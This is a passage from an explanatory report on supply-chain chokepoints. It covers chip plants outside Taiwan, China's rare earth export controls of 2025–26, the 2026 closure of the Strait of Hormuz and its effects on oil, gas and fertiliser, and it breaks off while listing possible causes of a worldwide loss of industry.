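In Japan, TSMC has a plant in Kumamoto that makes older kinds of chips, largely for cars and cameras. Rapidus, a new company with heavy government backing, hopes to mass-produce 2 nm chips in Hokkaido from 2027. TSMC and three European partners are building a plant in Dresden that should start making older kinds of chips around the end of 2027. Intel cancelled a more advanced German plant, in Magdeburg, in 2025. The Kumamoto and Dresden plants would help in a repeat of the 2021 chip shortage, but for some years Europe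 will have no foundry that can make an AI processor or the main chip of a new phone.

Once all the Arizona plants that TSMC had announced by 2025 are finished, they should hold about 30% of its capacity for 2 nm and newer chips, according to the City of Phoenix. Losing Taiwan would then be much less damaging than it would be now, though still severe. But Tom's Hardware's *TSMC starts construction its 1.6nm and 2nm-capable U.S. fab* reports that Taiwanese law forbids TSMC to take its most advanced process abroad, so the newest chips will come from Taiwan first. TSMC is also adding plants in Taiwan, as Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* shows.

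A plant in Arizona also needs nearly everything that a plant in Taiwan needs. Its EUV machines come from the Netherlands and many of its wafers and chemicals from Japan. Chip plants use helium, some of it from the Gulf, and rare earths, most of them from China. More than 5% of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy comes from China, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). TSMC began early work on its first packaging plant in Arizona only in 2026. Until plants like it open, many of the advanced chips made in Arizona will have to cross the Pacific for packaging before anyone can use them.

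## China's export controls on rare earths

On 4 April 2025 China began to require export licences for seven rare earth metals and for magnets that contain them. Within weeks, carmakers on three continents were short of magnets, although no mine or factory had suffered damage. Unlike Renesas in 2011 and Baxter in 2024, Chinese magnet makers were physically able to ship their goods, but they had to wait for permission from their government, which was in a trade dispute with the United States.

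### From ore to magnet

The rare earths are 17 metals with very similar chemistry. Most of them aren't especially rare, and cerium is about as common in the Earth's crust as copper. Hensel lists uses ranging from light bulbs and hospital scanners to nuclear power plants. The most important use is in strong permanent magnets, which combine neodymium and praseodymium with iron and boron. Electric car motors, wind turbines and hard disks use these magnets. Heat weakens the magnets, so manufacturers add a little dysprosium or terbium to those that must work in a hot motor.

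Rare earths are difficult to refine because the metals are so alike. Their atoms differ in diameter by only fractions of an angstrom (a ten-billionth of a metre), according to China-US Focus. Refiners dissolve the ore in acid and mix it with an oily solvent that takes up one metal slightly more readily than its neighbour. If each stage multiplied the ratio between two metals by 1.5, going from equal parts to a thousand to one would take about 17 stages. Real plants use hundreds of tanks because they have many metals to separate and must recover what each stage leaves behind.

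China accounts for roughly 60% of the world's rare earth mining, more than 90% of refining and close to 90% of magnet production, according to *From Industrial Policy to Coercion*, a paper on American dependence. The International Energy Agency's estimates for 2024, which cover only the rare earths used in magnets, are 60% of mining, 91% of refining and 94% of magnet production. The US Geological Survey puts China's share of all rare earth mining nearer 70%.

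A mine gives a country little protection if nobody there can refine the ore. Until April 2025, Mountain Pass in California, the only large American rare earth mine, sent much of its output to China for refining. A country with its own refinery may still have to send the metal to China to be made into magnets. Rhodium Group's *Critical Mineral Chokepoints Extend Far Beyond Mining and Refining* finds the same pattern in other goods made from critical minerals, such as silicon wafers.

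China reached this position through decades of subsidies, weak enforcement of environmental rules and very large plants. One estimate in *From Industrial Policy to Coercion* puts Chinese investment in critical minerals at about $57 billion between 2000 and 2021, compared with $2 billion from the United States and Europe together. USCC's *Chained to China* (2025), a report by a commission that advises the US Congress, describes creating such chokepoints as an explicit goal of Chinese policy. Western companies also helped because they were happy to move a polluting process abroad, as Wilse-Samson notes in *Global Supply Chains and Critical Infrastructure*.

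### The controls of 2025 and 2026

China had already restricted gallium, germanium and several other minerals when Carnegie Endowment (2025) predicted in February 2025 that rare earths would probably follow. China introduced the licensing requirement in April in retaliation for new American tariffs, but applied it to exports to all countries. In May, Chinese magnet exports were about three quarters lower than a year earlier. Ford closed a plant in Chicago for a week, Suzuki stopped making its Swift in Japan for more than two weeks, and several European parts makers shut production lines. Some aerospace companies had to ration their supplies.

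Licensing can stop a factory even if officials approve every application, because a review may take 45 working days, or nine weeks. A motor maker with six weeks' stock of magnets would then lose three weeks of production.

American and Chinese negotiators met in London in June, and exports recovered over the summer. They fell again in September, according to Reuters' *Fall in China's exports of rare earth magnets stokes supply chain fears* (2025). On 9 October China announced much wider controls. Baskaran calls them China's most stringent yet in *China’s New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains* (2025). The new controls added five more rare earths and covered foreign products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value, so a German company could have needed a Chinese licence to send a motor to Ukraine.

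Donald Trump threatened a 100% tariff in response. He and Xi Jinping reached a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. Fortune (2025) reported that Washington dropped the tariff threat and rolled back an expansion of its curbs on Chinese companies. China paused the October controls until 10 November 2026, according to Jones Day's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule, China Pauses Rare Earth Export Controls* (2025).

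The two governments described the truce differently. The White House said China had promised the "de facto removal" of all the controls it had imposed since 2023, through general licences. Teer (2026), in *Dismantling China's Supply-Chain Weapon*, points out that China never publicly announced this and kept the April licensing requirements. He finds that China approved far fewer general licences than expected and that exports of key materials stayed well below normal into 2026.

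Early in 2026 China also cut off some exports to Japan, after Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that Japanese forces might intervene if China attacked Taiwan. *From Industrial Policy to Coercion* says China halted all exports of certain materials to Japan. In Xinhua's *China's position on safeguarding industrial, supply chains of critical minerals unchanged* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry describes a narrower ban on goods for Japan's military and any other goods that could strengthen it. The second category is broad enough to cover goods for many civilian factories.

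Trump and Xi met again in Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026. The White House said China would address shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium. Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *China’s rare earth export controls show little sign of easing* notes that the White House no longer claimed China would "effectively eliminate" its controls, which suggests that Washington had accepted the licences. An analyst quoted by S&P Global (2026) called the list "curious" because China had never included neodymium in the April controls and there was no apparent shortage of it elsewhere.

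Enforcement became stricter after the summit. In June the commerce ministry set up channels for reporting evasion and added penalties (Gao, 2026, *China tightens export controls on strategic minerals with new whistleblower system*). In July it banned exports of *dual-use* goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to 14 European organisations, including the German arms maker Rheinmetall. Many observers saw this as a reply to European sanctions on Chinese companies the day before (Shanghai Metals Market, 2026, *China Puts EU Entities in Export Control Watchlist, Targeting Rare-Earth Supply Chains*). In September, Jui (2026) wrote in *China tightens rare earth controls, exposing hidden vulnerabilities in Taiwan's supply chain* that the effects were reaching Taiwan.

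China's magnet exports to the United States fell to 512 tonnes in August, 20% less than in July and 13% less than a year earlier, according to MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026). They were still far above the 46 tonnes that Chinese customs recorded in May 2025.

On 9 November, China extended the pause on the October controls by two months. Ten days later, Trump and Xi held their third meeting of the year, which was friendly but left disputes over export controls unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

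### What is in force now

The position in early December 2026 is as follows.

| Chinese measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Licences for seven rare earths and related magnets | In force |
| October 2025 controls on five more rare earths and on foreign goods with traces of Chinese rare earths | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
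| Ban on dual-use exports to American military users | In force |
| Ban on dual-use exports that could help Japan's military | In force |
| Ban on dual-use exports to the 14 European organisations | No announced end date |

The dates come from Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) and Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The pause does not cover the seven metals that still need licences, including dysprosium and terbium, which makers of heat-resistant magnets need most. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms that the ban on sales to the American military continues.

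### Power over a hub

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained this kind of power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Networks of trade, finance and data tend to grow around a few hubs, because people gain from joining a hub that others already use. A government with legal authority over a hub can cut others off, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also watch what passes through and learn other people's secrets, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could see into every cell.

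Their best-known example is SWIFT, the Belgian company whose messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. After the attacks of September 2001, American officials used its records to trace terrorist money. In 2012, under American pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks to comply with European law.

China's export licences let it both monitor foreign buyers and restrict their supplies. Applicants must tell the ministry who will use the magnets and for what, so officials learn which foreign factories depend on which materials. Guests on Sinica Podcast's *The China Chokepoints Nobody's Watching* describe the system as a form of surveillance that lets China raise or lower the pressure at will. They also call rare earths an unusually cheap weapon. Rare earths and magnets together made up only about 0.1% of China's exports by value in 2024, so China loses little export revenue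 by withholding them.

Rare earths fit the theory less well than SWIFT does. A rival to SWIFT is nearly useless until most banks have joined it, but a second refinery can help its customers from its first delivery. China's hold over rare earths should therefore be easier to break, at least in principle.

The United States uses the same methods, most visibly in its controls on advanced chips. China's 0.1% rule resembles an American rule that stopped foreign factories from supplying the Chinese company Huawei. China says its own controls protect national security and keep its materials out of weapons. That is a plausible reason to refuse Rheinmetall, but it doesn't explain why civilian carmakers ran short just after the American tariffs. In October 2026 a ministry spokesperson offered to keep easing licences for Europe and hoped Europe would reciprocate with licences for Chinese companies,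 according to Global Times' *China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export licenses* (2026). This suggests that China treats the licences as a bargaining chip.

### Why models of accidents miss this danger

In Elliott and colleagues' model of supply networks, every link is equally likely to fail. But a government that wants concessions will target the link whose failure would do the most damage.

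Suppose ten countries refine a metal and one of them, picked at random, stops. The average loss is 10% of supply whatever their shares, because the ten shares add up to 100%. If each country has 10%, a deliberate cut-off by one of them also removes 10% of supply. If one has 91% and the others 1% each, the average loss from a random stoppage is still 10%, but the largest country can withhold 91%.

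The effective number of suppliers also depends on the kind of shock. China has many refineries and magnet plants in different provinces, so a fire at one of them would hardly matter to foreign buyers. But a licensing rule or export ban covers all of them on the same day, so in that case they count as a single supplier.

In the rough formula for losses, *T* is the time until supply returns or users replace it. After a flood, engineers can estimate *T* from the damage to the factories. Users can't predict the length of an export ban this way, because the exporting government can keep the ban in place for longer than buyers' stocks last, or end the shortage suddenly once it gets what it wants.

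China can also try to stop buyers from getting its goods through other countries. British merchants got around the embargo of 1717 this way, by buying Swedish iron through Holland. China's July 2026 order forbids foreigners to pass Chinese dual-use goods on to the 14 listed organisations. The rule is hard to enforce abroad, which may be why the ministry wants informers.

Economists have begun to add politics to their measures of dependence. In 2021, the European Commission examined about 5,000 traded products and found 137 in sensitive industries for which the European Union depended heavily on outside suppliers. Ülgen (2026), in *From Trade Dependence to Geopolitical Leverage*, first scores products on how concentrated their suppliers are and how hard they are to replace, then considers how closely the supplier's politics match Europe's. This is an improvement, although political alignment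 can change much faster than a refinery can be built. Bromley (2026), in *Critical Conditions*, similarly argues that officials can't tell from a map of bottlenecks which ones a rival is likely to use.

### Rare earths and hard drives

A bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, compares rare earths with the hard drives that ran short after the Thai floods of 2011. The bulletin, *Chokepoints in global supply chains* (Gambacorta, 2026), concludes that concentrated supply and poor substitutes can make efficient supply chains vulnerable. But the consequences of a chokepoint depend on its nature.

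In both shortages, a large share of supply came from one country and users had no good substitute, but the suppliers wanted different things. Western Digital lost money every day its factory was shut, and its rivals were eager to take its customers. China's government gained bargaining power from the rare earth shortage, and its rivals had almost no refineries with which to take over the business. The drive shortage therefore ended as fast as people could clean and repair machines, while the rare earth shortage eased when the two governments made a deal.

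In a more reassuring companion bulletin, *Chokepoint disruptions and their macroeconomic consequences*, Zampolli (2026) finds that substitution and stocks have helped limit the loss of output from such disruptions, often at the cost of higher input prices. This fits the events of 2025, when stoppages were short and hardly affected national output. But output may understate the harm when a cut-off is deliberate. Washington gave up policies partly to avoid a longer shortage, so those concessions were much of the harm.

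### Do embargoes wear out?

Some analysts think a government can use export controls as a weapon only a few times. High prices encourage buyers to use less, build up stocks and open new mines, so each embargo weakens the next. An article on the defence website War on the Rocks argues that Chinese pressure has strengthened support in both American parties for alternative supplies. It adds that export controls hurt China's own magnet makers, because traders hoard material and domestic prices rise.

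The claim about hoarding fits poorly with the market for yttrium, which chipmakers need. TechNews' *中國稀土禁令發威* (2026), a report from Taiwan, describes a 150-fold gap in the price of yttrium oxide, presumably between buyers inside and outside China. Chinese manufacturers that can buy cheap yttrium have an advantage over foreign rivals. However, Chinese magnet makers lose foreign sales when export licences are delayed.

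In September 2010, the Japanese coast guard detained a Chinese trawler captain near islands that both countries claim. Chinese customs then reportedly stopped shipments of rare earths to Japan, which got close to 90% of its supply from China. China denied ordering a halt, and economists who later studied Japanese customs records have questioned how complete it was. Japan released the captain within weeks, and shipments were moving again by the end of the year. Prices rose roughly tenfold over the following year, partly because China had already cut its export quotas.

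Buyers responded much as the argument implies they would. Glass polishers and oil refiners cut their use of rare earths, and magnet makers found ways to use less dysprosium. Japan's government helped to finance Lynas, an Australian company with a refinery in Malaysia. Prices had lost most of their gains by 2013. Japan's dependence on China for rare earths fell to about 60%, and China's share of world rare earth mining has fallen from 97% in 2010.

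But little refining moved out of China. Once prices collapsed, few investors wanted to build refineries that had to compete with China's. Molycorp, which had reopened Mountain Pass, went bankrupt in 2015, and Lynas survived largely because its Japanese lenders were patient. Fifteen years after the first warning, China could still halt production at car factories abroad. Even Japan, which had prepared longest, remained exposed. According to a Global Times headline from August 2026, Japan's imports of dysprosium raw materials fell 82% in the first half of the year, though Japanese firms may have had stocks to draw on.

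So the effect of one embargo wore off, but China kept the power to impose another. Teer argues in ChinaTalk's *Rare Earths* that subsidies alone won't change this, because China can flood the market whenever rivals appear. He wants allied governments to also guarantee demand by aligning their tariffs and procurement rules.

The United States now does some of this. Its defence department took a stake of about 15% in MP Materials, which owns Mountain Pass, and guaranteed it at least $110 a kilogram for neodymium and praseodymium for ten years. From January 2027 the department may not buy the main types of rare earth magnet if any stage of their production took place in China. The price guarantee protects MP Materials from the kind of fall in prices that ruined Molycorp, but military demand is too small to support an industry.

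### What a second source costs

*From Industrial Policy to Coercion* expects most new rare earth projects to reach full scale only around 2035 or later. China-US Focus says the average rare earth facility takes 18 years to start operating. That seems too long for a refinery, but it is close to the International Energy Agency's average of about 16 years from discovery to first production for mines of all kinds. Lynas received a licence to build its refinery in Malaysia in 2008 and was selling refined products in 2013, but it did not refine heavy rare earths such as dysprosium until 2025.

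In *A price worth paying*, the agency's economists Dhir and Kim call the extra cost of safer supplies a "mineral security premium" and treat it as insurance. The American price guarantee gives an idea of its size. When the government agreed to it in July 2025, the market price was about $60 a kilogram, so the premium was about $50. An electric car with 1.5 kilograms of magnets contains about 0.45 kilograms of the two metals, so the premium adds around $22 to its cost.

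For a factory that makes 1,000 cars a day on 250 days a year, that comes to $5.6 million a year. If the company earns $4,000 on each car, it would recover the premium by avoiding about a day and a half of lost production each year. Refining and magnet making outside China would add to the cost, but the insurance still looks cheap. A carmaker may still refuse it, because a rival that buys from China saves $22 per car in years without a supply disruption.

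Stockpiling is cheaper still. A country that builds a million such cars a year uses 30 tonnes of dysprosium if the magnets contain 2% of the metal. Two years' supply would fit in about three shipping containers and cost $54 million even at $900 a kilogram, roughly three times the price before April 2025. A government would have to buy it while China was still granting licences, and would need a factory to turn it into magnets. Carmakers could store finished magnets instead, but each motor needs its own shape and grade, so the stock would lose its value when the model changed.

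## The closing of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026

The United States and Israel began strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026, and within a week hardly any ships were sailing through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. Apart from a few weeks in June and early July, the strait has been dangerous or nearly impassable since. Seven countries export oil or gas through it, but a Japanese company that bought from Kuwait, Iraq and Qatar as a precaution still depended on this one channel, which is about 33 kilometres wide at its narrowest.

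### What the strait carried

In the week before the war, 38% of seaborne crude oil passed through the strait, according to *Strait of Hormuz Disruptions* (2026), a briefing from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. So did 29% of liquefied petroleum gas (LPG), which many households cook with, and 19% each of refined oil products and liquefied natural gas (LNG). News reports often put the oil figure at about a fifth because they compare it with total oil consumption. Asian buyers took more than four fifths of both the crude and the LNG. Only 3% of container trade used the strait, so the world lost fuels and raw materials rather than finished goods.

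About a third of the fertiliser traded by sea came from the Gulf, some 16 million tonnes in 2024. Two thirds of that was urea, the most common nitrogen fertiliser. UN News' *Strait of Hormuz disruption hits energy, fertilizer and industrial trade* (2026) puts the strait's share of traded urea at a third, while Noria Research's *The War on Iran and the Complex Economics of Fertilisers and Food* puts its share of urea traded by sea at 43%. Noria Research also gives 44% for sulfur and more than a quarter for ammonia, which factories use to make nitrogen fertiliser.

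Qatar also produced about a third of the world's helium as a by-product of its natural gas. Chip plants and hospital scanners need helium, but unlike the quartz from Spruce Pine, it is difficult to stockpile. It travels as a liquid just above absolute zero and starts to boil away after about six weeks in a shipping container.

### From February to December

An average of 129 ships a day used the strait between 1 and 27 February. By the second week of March, UNCTAD reported that traffic had fallen by 97%. Some insurers withdrew their cover altogether, as Processing Magazine's *Fertilizer markets shift from price to supply access after Hormuz disruption* notes, and owners feared for their ships and crews. Higher insurance premiums alone can't explain the drop. In UNCTAD's example, the war premium for a $100 million tanker rises from $250,000 to $1 million a voyage. Such a tanker carries about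 two million barrels, so the increase adds less than 40 cents a barrel, which desperate buyers would have paid.

On 7 April the United States and Iran announced a two-week ceasefire. Iran offered safe passage to ships that coordinated with its armed forces. The United States rejected this condition and, after talks in Pakistan failed on 11 April, announced a blockade of Iranian ports. In mid-June the two sides agreed to end the war, reopen the strait and lift the blockade, according to OE Digital's *IEA expects gradual Hormuz recovery, oversupplied market in 2027*. Tankers that had been stuck for months rushed out. Fighting resumed on 7 and 8 July, and the strait was soon effectively closed again.

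The table shows how oil exports and prices changed as these events unfolded. Its figures come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises industrialised countries. Exports include oil that left by pipeline as well as by ship. North Sea Dated is the price of actual cargoes due for delivery soon.

| 2026 | Gulf oil exports (million barrels a day) | North Sea Dated (dollars a barrel) |
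|---|---|---|
| February, before the war | 24 | about 70 |
| Early April | 11 | peak of 144 that month |
| Start of July | 20 | 68 |
| Late July | about 12 | 97 |
| October | 18.4, without Oman | peak of 136 |
| Mid-November | not yet reported | about 93 |

Exports recovered in the autumn even though attacks continued. EconoTimes' *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (2026) reports 33 strikes on merchant ships in November, 18 of them on crude oil tankers. In early December the United States was again enforcing a blockade on Iranian oil, and at least 25 ships were anchored off Iran's Hormuz Island with no departure date.

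### Why the ship counts disagree

Some reports describe the strait as almost empty, while others from the same weeks describe it as fairly busy. Most ships broadcast their position by transponder, but captains who fear attack often switch theirs off, and some ships send false positions. Al-Monitor's *Strait of Hormuz commodity vessel transits stay in single digits, data shows* (2026) cites the tracking company Kpler's count of about five vessels on 31 August, which excludes ships with their transponders off.

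Early counts also change. On 6 October Kpler counted seven vessels, the lowest since 23 July, according to The National's *Hormuz traffic hits lowest level in two months as tanker attacks surge* (2026). Kpler must therefore have revised its August figure upwards.

| Source of count | Period | Ships a day | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kpler | 6 October | 7 | Commodity ships with transponders on |
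| Vortexa | 1–19 November | more than 26 | Oil and gas tankers, possibly missing some hidden ones |
| UKMTO | A week in November | 44 | Tracked ships, plus crossings reported by the US |
| JMIC | Early December | about 8 | Ships with transponders on |

UKMTO is a British office that warns merchant ships of danger, and JMIC is an information centre run by a naval coalition. The Vortexa figure comes from gCaptain's *Hormuz Tanker Traffic Rises This Month Even as Attacks Increase* (2026). *Gulf Oil Exports Recover as Hormuz Shipping Struggles* (Schuler, 2026) reports UKMTO's count, which was still about 65% below normal. This count is probably the best guide to total traffic because it includes hidden ships. However, UKMTO couldn't verify the American part of it, and the United States has an interest in showing that ships can get through.

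The export figures suggest that many hidden ships got through. If other routes carried about 7 million barrels a day in October, as they had in April, some 11 million went through the strait, more than half the normal amount. EconoTimes gives a similar estimate, 10 to 12 million, for early December. In September, Tan (2026) had already reported in *Vessels trickle through Strait of Hormuz as Middle East conflict persists* that producers were exporting oil on tankers with their transponders off while there was little visible traffic. Anyone who judged the oil supply by visible ships alone would have thought it much worse than it was.

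### Who ran short

The shortage hit Asia first. Between February and April, seaborne crude imports fell by 3.6 million barrels a day in China, 1.9 million in Japan, 1 million in South Korea and 760,000 in India, according to the IEA's May *Oil Market Report*. The Chinese figure overstates China's hardship, because the country had been adding to its stocks as late as March and could manage with fewer imports. Japan's loss was far more serious relative to the country's size.

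The IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2026) for April says that plastics and chemical plants across Asia cut production by 10% to 30% as their raw materials ran out. Airlines cancelled flights, and the price of jet fuel nearly tripled. India's use of LPG and a related gas fell by 12.5% in March. Homes and small businesses there burn most of it and have no easy substitute, so many families must have gone without cooking gas or returned to cooking with wood.

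Natural gas had even fewer ways out than oil. Gas exports fell 95%, according to an International Trade Centre analysis reported by UN News. A pipeline can carry crude to another port, but liquefied natural gas (LNG) has to be made at a plant that chills the gas to about −160°C, and all of Qatar's plants are inside the Gulf. Attacks also damaged Ras Laffan, the world's largest LNG complex, according to IntelliNews' *Gulf war poses major threat to global fertiliser markets and food security*. Repairing that kind of machinery can take years, even though ships can return within days of the strait reopening.

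The supply of crude has recovered much more than the supply of the fuels people burn. In October the Gulf exported about 82% of its normal amount of crude but only about half of its usual refined products and LPG. In mid-November diesel in Europe still cost nearly $180 a barrel, 77% more than before the war, while crude cost only about a third more. Drivers and farmers who needed diesel got little benefit from the fall in crude prices.

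### How the world covered the missing oil

The Gulf states had built pipelines around the strait long before they needed them. Saudi Arabia has one to the Red Sea, the United Arab Emirates has one to Fujairah, beyond the strait, and Iraq can pump oil to the Turkish coast. These routes carried less than 4 million barrels a day before the war and 7.2 million by early April. The increase used spare capacity that had looked wasteful in most years, and it replaced about a fifth of the oil that had stopped passing through Hormuz. The Saudi route is also vulnerable, because tankers going from the Red Sea to Asia normally pass through another narrow strait, the Bab el-Mandeb, where passage was also insecure in August.

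Governments also used their reserves. On 11 March the IEA's members agreed to release 400 million barrels, their largest release ever. Members in Asia and the Pacific would start at once, and those in Europe and the Americas at the end of the month (IEA, 2026). In early April the Gulf was exporting 13 million barrels a day less than normal. The release would have covered that whole loss for only about 31 days, but it was useful because it had to cover only part of it.

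In April the world produced 12.8 million barrels a day less oil than in February. Public and private stocks covered about 3.9 million barrels a day of the shortfall. Lower consumption and the surplus that producers had been pumping before the war covered most of the rest. By the end of July, stocks had fallen by 410 million barrels, to just under 7.9 billion, according to the IEA's August *Oil Market Report*. Much of the remaining oil can't be used because it has to stay in pipelines and tanks to keep the system working, and some belongs to governments that won't sell it.

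Accounts of how well the market coped usually give too little attention to lower consumption. World oil use in May was 5.3 million barrels a day below its level a year earlier, according to the IEA's July *Oil Market Report*. Some of that reduction was painless, such as when a video call replaced a business trip, but some of it came from families going without cooking gas.

The IEA kept expecting the strait to reopen within months, and had to keep cutting its forecasts for oil demand. In April it expected demand in 2026 to be 80,000 barrels a day lower than in 2025. By August the expected fall was 1.6 million barrels a day, and by November it was 2.7 million. As with rare earths, nobody could predict from engineering when supply would return, because that depended on two governments.

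In November the IEA forecast that supply would exceed demand by 1.7 million barrels a day in the last quarter of the year, according to gCaptain's *World Oil Market is Returning to Surplus as Gulf Exports Recover* (2026). The International Monetary Fund had judged in August that the world economy was withstanding the shock. Both assessments are good evidence that a rich, well-connected economy can survive the near-closure of its most important oil route. But UNCTAD's *Global maritime trade set to stall in 2026 amid shipping disruptions* (2026) forecasts that seaborne trade will stagnate this year, partly because of disruption to major shipping routes.

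### From a gas field to a harvest

Oil shortages reach filling stations within weeks, but fertiliser shortages take much longer to affect food supplies. To make nitrogen fertiliser, a factory takes hydrogen from natural gas and combines it with nitrogen from the air to make ammonia, then adds carbon dioxide to make urea. If ships stop collecting the fertiliser, the factory runs out of storage and has to shut down, usually within weeks.

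Sulfur comes from the same fields. Much of the Gulf's gas and oil contains poisonous sulfur compounds, which producers must remove before the fuel can be burned. Phosphate factories burn the recovered sulfur to make sulfuric acid, which they use to dissolve phosphate rock. Adding ammonia to the result gives diammonium phosphate (DAP), the most widely traded phosphate fertiliser. A tonne of DAP takes roughly 0.4 tonnes of sulfur, so every $100 increase in the price of a tonne of sulfur adds about $40 to its cost.

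The table follows a cargo of sulfur that should have left the Gulf for India in mid-July 2026, just after the strait closed again. The times are typical.

| Step | Usual time | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| Voyage to an Indian phosphate factory | 1–2 weeks | End of July |
| Making acid and then fertiliser | 2–4 weeks, including waiting | Late August |
| Moving bags to dealers and farms | 2–3 months | Early November |
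| Growing wheat, from sowing to harvest | 5 months | April 2027 |

The whole chain takes about nine months, and stocks held by a factory or dealer can delay the effect further. In northern Europe, where farmers sow wheat in autumn and harvest it the next summer, the chain takes about a year.

Urea can affect a harvest sooner. Farmers spread much of it on crops that are already growing, and many in Kenya and Tanzania sow maize in March and April, so a shipment that didn't leave the Gulf in early March could reduce a crop due that summer. Farmers in Europe and North America had generally bought much of their spring fertiliser before the war, which is one reason the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization could still forecast the second-largest world cereal harvest on record for 2026. The forecast is good news for people buying food this winter, but most of the crops it covers didn't depend on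 fertiliser from the months when the strait was closed.

### Why nitrogen recovered and phosphate did not

The price of urea roughly doubled within weeks of the closure, according to the food policy website Food Security Portal. It eased in May, when the northern spring season ended and China announced that it would lift its ban on urea exports. By September nitrogen prices were returning to pre-war levels, Glauber and Arita report in *How are fertilizer markets coping with the continued closure* (International Food Policy Research Institute, 2026). Phosphate was still scarce and expensive, and sulfur had become the main bottleneck.

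Nitrogen fertilizer was easier to replace because factories can make it almost anywhere, using nitrogen from the air and either gas or coal. China makes most of its urea from coal, so it didn't need supplies from the Gulf. When the price rises, plants with spare capacity produce more.

A higher price does much less to increase the supply of sulfur. Almost nobody produces oil or gas to get it, so the supply depends on the volume of oil refining and gas cleaning. The war reduced both. In July, refineries worldwide were processing nearly 5 million fewer barrels of crude a day than a year earlier, so sulfur output probably fell in places far from the fighting. Metal smelters also produce sulfuric acid, but only as a by-product, and it is awkward to ship. Canada has huge old heaps of sulfur, but they are a long way from any port.

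Phosphate makers also need phosphate rock and ammonia, and a shortage of any one of the three stops production. IENE's *Strait of Hormuz Crisis Triggers Global Fertilizer Supply Shock* (2026) reports that two large Saudi companies exported some of their products through the Red Sea, but Saudi supply fell by half. China might have made up part of the loss, but it has limited phosphate exports since 2021 to keep prices low for its own farmers. The limits were due to expire in August 2026, and *Chokepoint*, from the American research institute CSIS, warned that China might extend them because of the crisis.

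World Fertilizer's *Access, not cost, will define fertilizer markets after Hormuz* argues that money no longer guarantees supply. This fairly describes a phosphate factory that can't get sulfur, but farmers who can't afford fertiliser have never had guaranteed access to it, so insecure supply is not entirely new.

Phosphate is easier to skip for a year than nitrogen. Crops take up only part of the phosphate in the first season, and the rest builds up in the soil, so a field in France or Iowa that has been fertilised for decades can usually yield well without any more for a season or two. But many African fields have received very little phosphate and have no such reserve. Nitrogen washes out or escapes into the air, and most cereal crops need a fresh supply every year. If sulfur had recovered and urea had stayed scarce, the danger to next year's harvest would probably be greater.

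### Poor importers

In 2024 the Gulf supplied 54% of the fertiliser that Sudan imported by sea, 36% of Sri Lanka's, 31% of Tanzania's and 30% of Somalia's, according to UNCTAD. Australia's share was 32%, which made it about as exposed as Sri Lanka by this measure. These figures show which countries were at risk, but the countries that went without fertiliser are likely to be quite a different group. An Australian grain company can borrow money to outbid others for a cargo from elsewhere, while a Somali farmer can't. Sudan was also already at war. Trade protects people against famine only if they can pay, as was the case in colonial India.

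Governments that protected their own farmers made the fertiliser shortage worse for other countries. In the modelling analysis published by the Food Security Portal, export restrictions shield users at home but take fertiliser off the world market when it is already short. Subsidies let a country's own farmers keep buying as before, which raises the price for everyone else. The countries least able to pay for subsidies then have to compete for fertiliser with countries that subsidise it.

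A poor farmer may also lose more grain from each missing bag. A farmer who uses 200 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare can use 10% less and lose very little, because the last few kilograms add the least grain. On a maize field that gets only a little fertiliser, a kilogram of nitrogen often adds about 15 kilograms of grain. A 50-kilogram bag of urea contains 23 kilograms of nitrogen, so a farmer who can't afford the bag loses about 345 kilograms of maize, enough to feed an adult for almost two years at half a kilogram a day.

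Losses like these hardly show up in world statistics. If a million small farmers each went without one bag of fertiliser, they would lose 345,000 tonnes of maize, about 0.01% of a world cereal harvest of roughly 3 billion tonnes. People can therefore go hungry in the places that lost the fertiliser even when the world harvest is at or near a record.

Falling nitrogen prices don't prove that these farmers are buying again, since prices also fall when buyers give up. Pre-war prices weren't low either, as fertiliser had already become 18% more expensive in 2025, according to CSIS. In an April forecast reproduced in Caithness Business' *Fertilizer prices surge as Strait of Hormuz disruptions tighten supplies*, the World Bank expected prices to ease in 2027 but warned that they might not if the disruption lasted beyond the third quarter of 2026. The disruption has now lasted longer than that.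 South Asian farmers have already sown most of the wheat that they will harvest next spring, and East African farmers will need fertiliser for their main maize crop from March.

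## A worldwide loss of industry

In most of the disasters described so far, people outside the damaged area supplied what was missing. Engineers from the rest of Japan helped repair the chip factory at Naka, and American hospitals got saline from Ireland. No shock has stopped industry everywhere at once, so nobody knows how people would manage without an undamaged region to send food, parts or engineers. The strongest argument that modern economies are fragile depends on this untested case. If every producer stopped at once, their number and location would hardly matter, and people would depend on substitutes, stocks and their own ability to rebuild.

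Past collapses are a limited guide, partly because they were regional. Baum (2018) also points out in *Resilience to global catastrophe* that none of the civilisations that fell had modern science or a population of more than seven billion, both of which might help people recover today. Past collapses were also slow, typically taking at least seventy years and often as long as two centuries, according to Davies, whereas a power grid can fail in seconds.

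### Four possible causes

*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) names four events that might stop industry worldwide, all by disabling electricity grids.

- In a nuclear war, a warhead exploding high above the atmosphere would release gamma rays, which create an electromagnetic pulse that overloads electronics. One explosion could affect the whole mainland United States.
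- A severe solar storm would disturb the Earth's magnetic field and drive currents through long power lines, which can ruin large transformers. These are often custom-made and take 12 to 24 months to replace, even when the factories that build them have power.
- Attackers could disable many grids at once through their computers.
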